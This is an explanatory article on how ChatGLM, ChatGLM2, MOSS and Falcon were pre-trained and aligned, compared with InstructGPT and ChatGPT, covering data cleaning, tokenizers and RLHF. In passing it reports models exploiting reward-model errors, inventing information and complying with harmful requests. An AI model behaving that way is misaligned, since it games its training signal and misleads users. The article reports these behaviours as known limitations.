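# How ChatGLM, ChatGLM2, MOSS and Falcon were trained and aligned, compared with ChatGPT

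## The models compared and how ChatGPT was trained

ChatGLM, ChatGLM2, MOSS and Falcon are large language models that research groups in China and the United Arab Emirates released in 2023, after the American company OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022. A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token can be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. At each step, the model uses billions of numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts these parameters.

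ChatGLM, ChatGLM2, MOSS and Falcon are open-weight models, which means their parameters are available for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models and train them further, whether or not the developers also published their data and code. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps ChatGPT's parameters on its own servers.

### The open models

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, develops the ChatGLM family with Tsinghua University in Beijing. ChatGLM-6B is the small version of a 130-billion-parameter model, which went online as a chat service the same day ChatGLM-6B was released. According to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the team chose the smaller model's size partly so that people could run it on consumer graphics cards, and it drew far more attention than they had expected. ChatGLM2-6B, which the team trained from scratch, followed three months later.

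In *MOSS*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai describe their attempt to build something like ChatGPT on an academic budget. They made MOSS available on a public website two months before they released its parameters. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made Falcon in three sizes.

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
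| ChatGLM-6B | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | 14 March 2023 | 6.2 billion | Chinese, English | Developer's own, narrower than that of ChatGLM2-6B |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | 25 June 2023 | about 6 billion | Chinese, English | Code: Apache 2.0. Weights: developer's own, free for research, and for business after a questionnaire |
| MOSS | Fudan University | Online 20 February 2023, weights April 2023 | 16 billion | Chinese, English | Weights: AGPL 3.0 |
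| Falcon-7B and 40B | Technology Innovation Institute | 25 May 2023 | 7 and 40 billion | English, other European languages | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 billion | English, other European languages | Developer's own "responsible use" licence |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. AGPL 3.0 also allows commercial use, but anyone who offers a modified version to the public must publish the modifications. The terms for ChatGLM2-6B come from its model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*. Sun and colleagues date ChatGLM's release to 13 March, while its developers give 14 March.

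Falcon's planned training mix contains no Chinese, so it can't be included in comparisons of how well these models handle Chinese, and a poor answer to a Chinese question is no evidence about the quality of its training. It is included here partly because it routinely appears in lists of open alternatives to ChatGPT, such as the comparison table in Sun and colleagues' paper. It is also by far the largest of the group, and its developers documented the first and most expensive stage of training in unusual detail. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports mainly on that stage and leaves fine-tuning and alignment to future work. Falcon is therefore much more useful for comparing data, size and computing costs than for comparing the later stages.

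### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developers collect a very large body of text, hide a token, and have the model assign probabilities to the tokens that could fill the gap. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more probable, and repeats this across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. GPT models always predict the next token, while ChatGLM's developers also have their models fill gaps inside a passage. The result, called a base model, has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction.

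A base model treats a request as another document to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the base model OpenAI described in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further requests for stories. One writing exercise often follows another on the web, so this was a plausible continuation, but it was useless as an answer.

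Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is the simplest fix. People write example prompts with good answers, and the developers continue training the model on them with the same method as before. The model then gives a high probability to text that looks like an answer. This is expensive because someone has to write every answer. Each example also shows the model only one acceptable response, without showing how much worse other responses would be.

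Judging answers is easier than writing them, so developers can have the model produce several answers to one prompt and ask people which they like better. These recorded choices are called preference data. The developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

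In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This combination of human preferences, a reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weak point is that the reward model copies human judgement imperfectly, so training that optimizes too hard for a high score will produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

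### InstructGPT step by step

OpenAI described ChatGPT's training only briefly, in its November 2022 announcement. It called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said that it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data (OpenAI, 2022). Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT in a paper that gives exact numbers and formulas, so a comparison of an open model's training with ChatGPT's has to start from that paper.

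The team began with GPT-3 in versions of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and how well they answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who filled in a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the evaluation did not measure exactly what the training had aimed for.

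Prompts came from two places. Customers had typed many of them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, after a notice that OpenAI might train on them. The labellers wrote the rest, because at the start hardly any customer addressed GPT-3 with plain instructions. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal data. Each stage had its own set:

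| Stage | Prompts for training | From labellers | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

These numbers are small compared with the roughly one trillion tokens of a pre-training run. More than 96% of the material was English, and Chinese was only one of the twenty or more languages that made up the rest. InstructGPT could still follow instructions in other languages, but it often replied in English, and Chinese developers had an obvious reason to fill this gap.

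For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the written answers for 16 passes. Training usually ends when the model's predictions on unseen answers stop improving, which happened here after one pass. The researchers trained for longer because people preferred the answers the model then gave.

The reward model has 6 billion parameters, even for the largest InstructGPT. A version with 175 billion was unstable in training and would have made the next stage much more expensive. To train it, the researchers showed a labeller between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which makes 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. For each pair, the training computes this loss:

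$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}}\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{better}}$ is the reward model's score for the answer that the labeller ranked higher, and $s_{\text{worse}}$ is its score for the other. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The training program averages the loss over the $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs in each ranking, so that a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four. It then averages over all the rankings and adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the result.

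In an invented example, a labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 73%. The loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.69. Lowering the loss therefore raises A's score relative to B's, and the gradient is almost three times as large when the scores are swapped as when they are in the right order.

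The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss of 0.31, so the absolute level is arbitrary. The researchers shifted the scale so that the labellers' own written answers score 0 on average.

To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labellers correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models came close to the level of agreement between people, and their remaining error comes largely from disagreement among labellers.

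For reinforcement learning the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the model. Each round is short. The model receives a customer's prompt, writes one answer, gets one score, and the round ends. Training ran for 256,000 such rounds, about eight for every prompt, and maximised this quantity:

$$J = \text{mean}\left[\,s - \beta \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\,\right] + \gamma \cdot \text{mean}\left[\,\ln q_{\text{new}}\,\right]$$

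The first mean is over answers that the model writes during training, and $s$ is the reward model's score for an answer. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer after its prompt. $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model from which training started, which stays frozen, gives to the same answer. The second mean is over passages of pre-training text, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a passage. The first bracket therefore contains the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$, which sets the penalty's strength, was 0.02.

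The penalty is small for each token but adds up over an answer. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the model in training makes each of them 1.28 times as probable as the fine-tuned model did. The logarithm of 1.28 is about 0.25, which comes to about 50 over 200 tokens. Multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of about 1. If the reward model gave the answer 1.5, the penalty cuts its reward by two thirds, to 0.5. The penalty thus limits how far the model can move from the fine-tuned one in search of answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

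The last term was added because, in early runs, reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. They undid most of it by continuing to train on ordinary pre-training text at the same time, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8. Raising $\beta$ instead did not work, because the rewards fell and scores on two of the reading tests never fully recovered.

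The main result is that labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction and examples, the figure was 71%. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is the best indication of what the preference stages add on their own.

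These figures should be read with caution because the judges were mostly the people whose preferences had shaped the model, and the prompts came from customers already using earlier versions of InstructGPT. However, labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results. The figures also do not show that the answers were correct. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT still added invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also mostly did what users asked, even when the request was harmful.

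Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took far less computing than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, so the two later stages together used less than 2% as much computing as pre-training. Only this small computing requirement was encouraging for a university group, since somebody still had to pay for the base model and the labellers.

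### What is known about ChatGPT itself

InstructGPT's data consisted mostly of single instructions, whereas OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to hold a conversation. Its trainers therefore wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue form. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a message from the model at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then applied PPO and repeated the process several times.

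The base model was a member of the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. Beyond that the announcement has almost no numbers.

| | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | ChatGPT at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3 | A GPT-3.5 model |
| Parameters | 175 billion in the largest version | Undisclosed |
| People who supplied data | About 40 labellers | "AI trainers", number undisclosed |
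| Data for supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts with answers | InstructGPT data plus new dialogues, number undisclosed |
| Preference data | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Rankings of two or more answers, number undisclosed |
| Reward model | 6 billion parameters | Size undisclosed |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, with $\beta$ = 0.02 and $\gamma$ = 27.8 | PPO in several rounds, settings undisclosed |
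| Computing work | 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, about 65 for the rest | Undisclosed |

OpenAI's announcement does not mention a KL penalty or the mixing in of pre-training text, but both were part of the method that OpenAI says it reused, so it is reasonable to assume that ChatGPT's training included them. There is no similar basis for inferring the model's size. Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023) stated that ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as MOSS. That figure is GPT-3's parameter count. Many articles of the time repeated it as a fact about ChatGPT, and it may or may not be right. Sun and colleagues listed both ChatGPT's parameters and its training tokens as "Unknown" in their table.

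The announcement gives more detail about ChatGPT's faults. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is often too wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and because of over-optimization of the reward model. OpenAI also gives two reasons why ChatGPT makes things up. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. In supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote answers from their own knowledge, which may cover more or less than the model has learned, so the model can pick up the habit of asserting things for which it has no basis.

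### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model predicts the next token, that its data included public and licensed material, and that RLHF followed. It gives no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. It adds that OpenAI plans to share more with outside parties who can advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report came out in March 2023, the same month as ChatGLM-6B, and everyone who built an open rival that year was working from the 2022 InstructGPT paper.

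OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token. Each layer contains 128 blocks, known as experts, and a small selector network sends each token to four of them. Pre-training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The computing time is the more valuable disclosure, because anyone who downloads the model can read the number of layers and experts from the files.

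The card gives much less detail about data. It says that OpenAI used "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", removed some hazardous biological material, and stopped at June 2024, but it doesn't list the sources. For post-training, it refers to reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose recipe the company has not published in detail. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues against calling such a model open source because nobody can properly study a model without knowing its training data and procedures. By that standard, Falcon was more open in 2023 than gpt-oss was two years later, since Falcon's developers released an extract of 600 billion tokens from their web data.

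In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT's answers match human preferences. It now also uses reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, science and programming, which trains its current models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, covers data and training in a few general sentences, which say that the datasets were diverse and filtered and that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It describes the model's safety tests at great length. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, at the launch, OpenAI said this was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training.

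OpenAI now publishes more detail about its data because Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest option on the form. It names Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and GPTBot, OpenAI's program for collecting web pages. It also lists material from partner companies, conversations of ChatGPT users who have not opted out, and examples that OpenAI engaged experienced professionals to produce. Some of the data is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models that it does not name. The summary does not give the number of parameters, the amount of computation or the proportions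 of the different sources.

OpenAI was slow to publish such summaries. The duty already applied when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a commentary from the European digital policy group Open Future, found that the description in that model's card was far less detailed than the template. The summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, a few days before the EU could begin to enforce the rule on 2 August. Other providers also keep to generalities. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 summaries that the lab located from various providers and found many of them vague, incomplete or hard to access.

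## Collecting and cleaning the pre-training text

Pre-training text largely determines which languages a base model can write and which facts it can reproduce. Falcon's developers published a separate paper about their web data, with experiments and the share of pages that remained after each cleaning stage. The MOSS team published a table of its sources. The ChatGLM team reported total token counts, the balance of Chinese and English for its first small model, and a list of source types for a later model.

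### From Common Crawl to RefinedWeb

Falcon's main source is RefinedWeb, a collection of English web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) describes how the team built RefinedWeb from pages that Common Crawl saved between 2008 and early 2023. They wanted three to six trillion tokens, far too many to select by hand, so they used a chain of automatic filters.

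The first filter uses only a page's address. It drops pages on 4.6 million banned domains, nearly all of them pornographic, and pages whose address contains suspicious words. One of the most explicit words is enough to drop a page, while milder ones such as "webcam" count only when at least two appear. The team did not search the text of the pages for such words, because filters that do so also remove medical and legal pages. The team also had to correct the domain list, which wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites. The filter also removes Wikipedia, Reddit, GitHub and other well-known sources, because the team wanted to test ordinary web text on its own and leave these sources for separate collections.

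Next, a program called trafilatura extracts the main text from the page's code and leaves out menus, advertisements and footers. A small classifier then identifies the language from short sequences of characters. It covers 176 languages, and the team discards any page whose best score is below 0.65, which usually means the page has no natural text. For RefinedWeb, the team keeps only the English pages. About 48% of the original pages remain after these steps, and the language step removes most of the others.

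The quality rules then remove pages with too many repeated lines or phrases, pages of unusual length, and pages with too many symbols for their number of words. Many of these pages are machine-generated spam. Next, the program goes through the remaining pages line by line, deleting lines that consist of a single word, a number or a counter such as "3 likes", and trimming phrases such as "Read more..." from short lines. If the affected lines make up more than 5% of a page's words, the program removes the whole page. This leaves 23% of the original material. Penedo and colleagues chose simple rules here rather than a classifier trained to recognise good writing, because such classifiers can remove too much text from minorities.

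The remaining text still contains many copies. Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly, and websites share licences, disclaimers and advertising copy. Duplicates encourage a model to memorise passages, so the team removed them in two steps, starting with pages that are almost the same. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long, so they used a method called MinHash, which gives each page a compact fingerprint. MinHash treats a page as the set of all its sequences of five words or word pieces. A hash function, which is a fixed formula with random-looking results, turns each sequence into a number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest one. It repeats this with many different hash functions. For each function, the probability that pages $A$ and $B$ have the same smallest number equals their overlap:

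$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator counts the sequences that occur in both pages, and the denominator counts the distinct sequences that occur in either. If the overlap is 80%, about 80% of the numbers in the two fingerprints agree. The Falcon team used 9,000 hash functions. The Pile, a popular English dataset from 2020, used 10. This gives a much rougher estimate, because an overlap of 80% will usually produce seven, eight or nine matches. When the Falcon team tried less aggressive settings of this kind, they removed fewer duplicates and got worse models.

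The other step finds passages that are identical token for token. The program sorts all positions in the text by the text that follows them, which puts identical passages next to each other in the list. It then cuts repeated passages of more than 50 tokens and keeps the rest of the page.

Penedo and colleagues compared the deduplication methods in a small experiment, training models with one billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and averaging their accuracy on three tests. The average was 43.5% without deduplication, 46.6% with MinHash alone, 47.2% with exact matching alone and 47.1% with both, so MinHash did not improve the score when exact matching was also used. The team still runs MinHash first because it is easier to apply to a huge collection and leaves less text for the exact search. Dropping every page that contained a repeated passage raised the average slightly further, to 47.9%,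 but would have left too little text.

About 12% of the original material survives the whole pipeline, leaving roughly five trillion tokens in ten billion documents. The team released only a random extract of 600 billion tokens and did not release the cleaning software, so outsiders can examine a sample of the result but can't rerun the process exactly.

### Web text against curated text

In 2023 most developers believed that a good model needed curated sources such as books, scientific papers and discussion forums, and that the quality of web pages alone was too low. GPT-3's developers had mixed the two, and The Pile was the best-known public mixture. Penedo and colleagues tested this belief by training otherwise identical models on different text. They trained models with one billion parameters on 27 billion tokens, and models with three billion parameters on 60 billion. The scores are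 average accuracies on six English tests, most of them multiple-choice, which the models answered with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb after language identification only | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb after the quality rules | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb after deduplication | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4, an earlier public web dataset | 55.7% | 59.6% |
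| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |

Almazrouei and colleagues, who report the same experiment, estimate that a difference of more than 1.38 points is very likely real. RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile is larger than that at both sizes. Its lead over C4 is too small to be conclusive, but C4 has only about 360 billion tokens, a tenth of what Falcon-180B needed. RefinedWeb also kept its advantage over The Pile in longer training. On a different set of tests, a one-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% after training on 350 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, compared with 57.8% for one trained on as many tokens from The Pile.

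Much of The Pile's disadvantage came from poor cleaning. When Penedo and colleagues ran it through their own filters and deduplication, which removed 66% of it, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%. That narrowed the gap to RefinedWeb from 2.8 points to 1.0, and the remaining gap could be chance. The results therefore do not show that web pages are better than books and papers as such. The tests also contain no programming, where The Pile would probably have scored higher than RefinedWeb because it deliberately includes code.

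A more general reason for caution about small differences on such tests is that results can depend on how the questions are worded. A survey by Yan and colleagues in CCL's *Proceedings of the Frontier Forum* (2023), the papers of a Chinese computational linguistics conference, tracked one model's accuracy as its training went from 20 to 100 billion tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.7% with one wording of the questions and rose from 71.6% to 77.1% with another. The Falcon team used the same wording for all its models, which makes the comparison fair, but a different wording might have produced a different ranking.

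Almazrouei and colleagues then tested whether adding curated text to good web text helps. They trained models with one billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and replaced 1, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of RefinedWeb with books, conversations or technical writing. No model trained on a mixture scored significantly better than one trained on web text alone. Accuracy dropped noticeably when books or technical writing made up more than half of the text. Conversations reduced accuracy the least, even at 100%. The researchers suggest that this is because conversations are more varied, or because they contain questions and instructions like those in the tests. All the tests used short texts, so they would not have shown whether books help a model keep track of long ones.

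### Falcon's final mixture and GPT-3's

The Falcon team included some curated text anyway, hoping it would help with uses that the tests did not cover. The final mixture is 76% English web pages, 8% web pages in other European languages, 6% books, 5% conversations, 3% code and 2% technical text, including scientific papers, patents and Wikipedia. All three sizes of Falcon use this mixture.

The shares are small partly because supply was limited. Almazrouei and colleagues decided not to repeat any text, because repetition can harm large models, and they planned for 3.5 trillion tokens. They had 215 billion tokens of books and 170 billion of conversations, and the plan used nearly all of both. The team later improved its pipeline and estimated that about a trillion tokens of code were available, but training had already started.

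Conversations from sites such as Reddit branch, because several people answer the same post and others answer them. Earlier projects took single paths through such a discussion, which either lost the other replies or repeated the first posts for every path. The Falcon team put the whole discussion into one sequence and had the model predict each comment only from the earlier posts in its own branch. In brief tests, this did not raise the scores.

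OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's pre-training text, so GPT-3's data mixture is the closest available comparison. The percentages in the table come from Almazrouei and colleagues, who sorted several models' data sources into the same categories.

| | GPT-3 | The Pile | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 60% | 18% | 84% |
| Web pages from selected sites | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| Books | 16% | 15% | 6% |
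| Technical text | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Code | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Conversations | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Tokens in training | 300 billion | 340 billion | 3,500 billion |
| Passes over the text | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1 |

GPT-3's developers instead trained a classifier on sources they considered good and kept the web pages that resembled them. Their deduplication removed only about 10% of the text, whereas RefinedWeb's removed about half of what had passed its quality rules. Falcon-180B was trained on almost twelve times as many tokens as GPT-3, and the Falcon team had to rely on the web to reach that number without repeating text.

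### Other languages, and why Falcon has no Chinese

Falcon's developers worried that other languages would take training away from English and make the model worse at it, as researchers had reported for multilingual models. They trained small models on text that was 10% non-English and tested them in English. One mixture added German, Spanish and French, and another added fifteen European languages. Each language mixture had its own vocabulary. They also trained a model on text that was 5% code.

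| Training text | Broad set of tests | Three low-noise tests |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| 10% German, Spanish and French | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| 10% of fifteen European languages | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| 5% code | 53.6% | 48.5% |

On the broad set of tests, every drop in score is well within the noise, which Almazrouei and colleagues put at one point. On the three less noisy tests, the drops are between 0.7 and 1.0 points, more than the half point they regard as likely to be a real change. Most of this comes from HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The researchers concluded that small amounts of other languages and code do little harm to the model's English.

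The Falcon team considered only languages with a Latin alphabet for which their pipeline could collect at least 10 billion tokens, although their list includes Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic. They don't explain the choice of alphabet in detail, but they point out that text in many languages is scarce and that Common Crawl favors European languages. Mandarin Chinese has the second-largest number of speakers but is only the sixth or seventh most common language in Common Crawl. Chinese would also have required more work, because Penedo and colleagues warn that the quality rules need adjusting for each language, and a rule that counts symbols per word makes little sense for a script without spaces between words.

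The experiment therefore does not show how much Chinese text would have harmed Falcon's performance. Chinese shares almost no words or letters with English, so it might interfere more than French does, or benefit less from the English text. Almazrouei and colleagues say that their results may not apply to languages without a Latin alphabet. The experiment also tested only English performance, so it does not show how well a model learns a language that makes up a few per cent of its text.

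### The MOSS corpus and transfer from English to Chinese

Chinese text was in short supply. Yan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MOSS, estimated that a developer could obtain about 599 billion tokens of it in 2023. The estimate is rough, but it is well below the trillion or more tokens that new models were already using. The largest sources were question-and-answer sites with 200 billion tokens, fiction with 120 billion, news with 100 billion and court judgments with 90 billion. Encyclopaedias contributed only 5 billion. The CCL survey adds that most cleaning software supported English rather than Chinese, and that advertisements on Chinese pages often appear in the middle of a sentence, where a filter that deletes whole lines can't remove them cleanly.

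The MOSS team made up its corpus mainly from English and code:

| Source | Type | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | English | 386.3 billion | 57.1% |
| BigQuery | Code | 119.2 billion | 17.6% |
| BigPython | Code | 71.7 billion | 10.6% |
| Chinese web pages | Chinese | 95.4 billion | 14.1% |
| Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia | Chinese | 4.5 billion | 0.7% |

MOSS's pre-training text totals 677 billion tokens, of which 191 billion are code and 100 billion are Chinese. The introduction to the MOSS paper gives slightly different figures, with 360 billion for English and 220 billion for code. MOSS started from CodeGen, an existing model that had already been trained on most of the English and code tokens. Sun and colleagues state on the model's download page that the Chinese corpus is private, so nobody else can check how well they cleaned it. The Falcon experiments suggest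 that The Pile was not the best English text for general language tasks, but RefinedWeb appeared only after the MOSS team had released its model.

Sun and colleagues used so much English partly because it was available and partly because they had run into serious difficulties when they tried to turn purely Chinese models into general assistants. They suspected that English text contains more general knowledge about the world, and that Chinese text would mainly have to teach the model Chinese grammar and culture. This only works if a model can express in Chinese what it has learned in English.

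MOSS's developers report that the base model could produce knowledge in Chinese that appeared only in English in its training text. They regard this as confirmation of their hypothesis that knowledge can transfer between languages, but they give no examples, test questions or success rates. A proper test would need a list of facts that the English part contains and the Chinese part doesn't, and would have to compare MOSS with a model trained on the Chinese part alone. It is hard to be sure that a fact is absent from 100 billion tokens, since a search for one phrase misses other ways of saying the same thing.

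The claim is still plausible, because InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages after fine-tuning almost entirely in English. But this is evidence that behaviour transfers, and a model could learn to follow instructions in Chinese without being able to recall in Chinese the facts it learned in English. For MOSS, the paper supports the idea that transfer sometimes happens, but doesn't show how often or for which kinds of knowledge.

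### The little that is known about ChatGLM's text

The developers of ChatGLM disclosed far less. The model card they published as THUDM on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, states that ChatGLM-6B was trained on about one trillion tokens of Chinese and English. The card for ChatGLM2-6B gives 1.4 trillion. Neither card names any source of the text or says how much of it is Chinese.

According to the developers' launch post, ChatGLM-6B was trained on equal amounts of Chinese and English. That makes about 500 billion Chinese tokens, about five sixths of the total that Yan and colleagues thought obtainable and five times as much Chinese as MOSS used. Dong's (2023) Tsinghua University slides, *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试*, give the same split for GLM-130B, the large base model that preceded ChatGLM, with 200 billion tokens in each language.

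Zeng and colleagues give more detail for GLM-4, the 2024 successor. They trained it on about ten trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, with a small amount of text from 24 other languages. The sources were web pages, Wikipedia, books, code and research papers. They removed exact and approximate duplicates, filtered out web pages with offensive language or placeholder text, and gave extra weight to books, Wikipedia and other educational sources. If extra weight means that the model was trained on the same book several times, this is the opposite of Falcon's rule against repetition. The paper gives no proportions, removal rates or experiments comparing different mixtures.

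Zeng and colleagues admit that after four generations of models, they had found no fundamental principle to guide how they collect, clean and select data. They credit more and better data for the improvement from ChatGLM-6B to ChatGLM2-6B, but they changed other parts of the model at the same time, so the published results can't show how much the data contributed.

Later figures confirm that Chinese web text is plentiful but far smaller than a modern corpus. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) lists 2.7 trillion bytes of Mandarin in one training set, along with 6.4 trillion of Russian and 1.7 trillion of German. A common Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so the Mandarin text contains about 0.9 trillion characters.

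### How a tokenizer handles Chinese

These totals depend on how a developer's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, does so. The tokens it can use make up its vocabulary. MOSS and GLM-4 both use byte-level byte pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes so that it can represent any text. It then finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds the combination to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. In an English sample, "t" and "h" soon become "th", then "the". If the sample contains hardly any Chinese, few Chinese characters become tokens.

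Take the sentence 北京今天下雨。, which means "It is raining in Beijing today." It has six characters and a full stop, each of which takes three bytes. In an invented English-centred vocabulary that has learned no Chinese combinations, the sentence falls apart into single bytes:

| Vocabulary | Division | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English-centred | 7 characters of 3 bytes each | 21 |
| Bilingual | 北京 (Beijing), 今天 (today), 下雨 (rain), 。 | 4 |

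The English translation would take about seven tokens. Real English-centred vocabularies usually include some combinations for common Chinese characters, so 21 is the worst case. Even so, a model that writes one token at a time needs up to five times as many steps for the same Chinese sentence. It can also take in less text at once. At three tokens per character, a limit of 2,048 tokens allows about 680 characters. Zeng and colleagues put GLM-4 at about two Chinese characters per token, and at that rate the same limit allows about 4,100.

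The MOSS team based its tokenizer on that of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained an additional Chinese tokenizer on about 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. The resulting vocabulary has 60,000 tokens, about 30% of them Chinese. For GLM-4, the developers learned Chinese and multilingual tokens separately and merged them with OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary to get 150,000 tokens. They did this mainly to speed up training, because fewer tokens for the same text mean fewer calculations.

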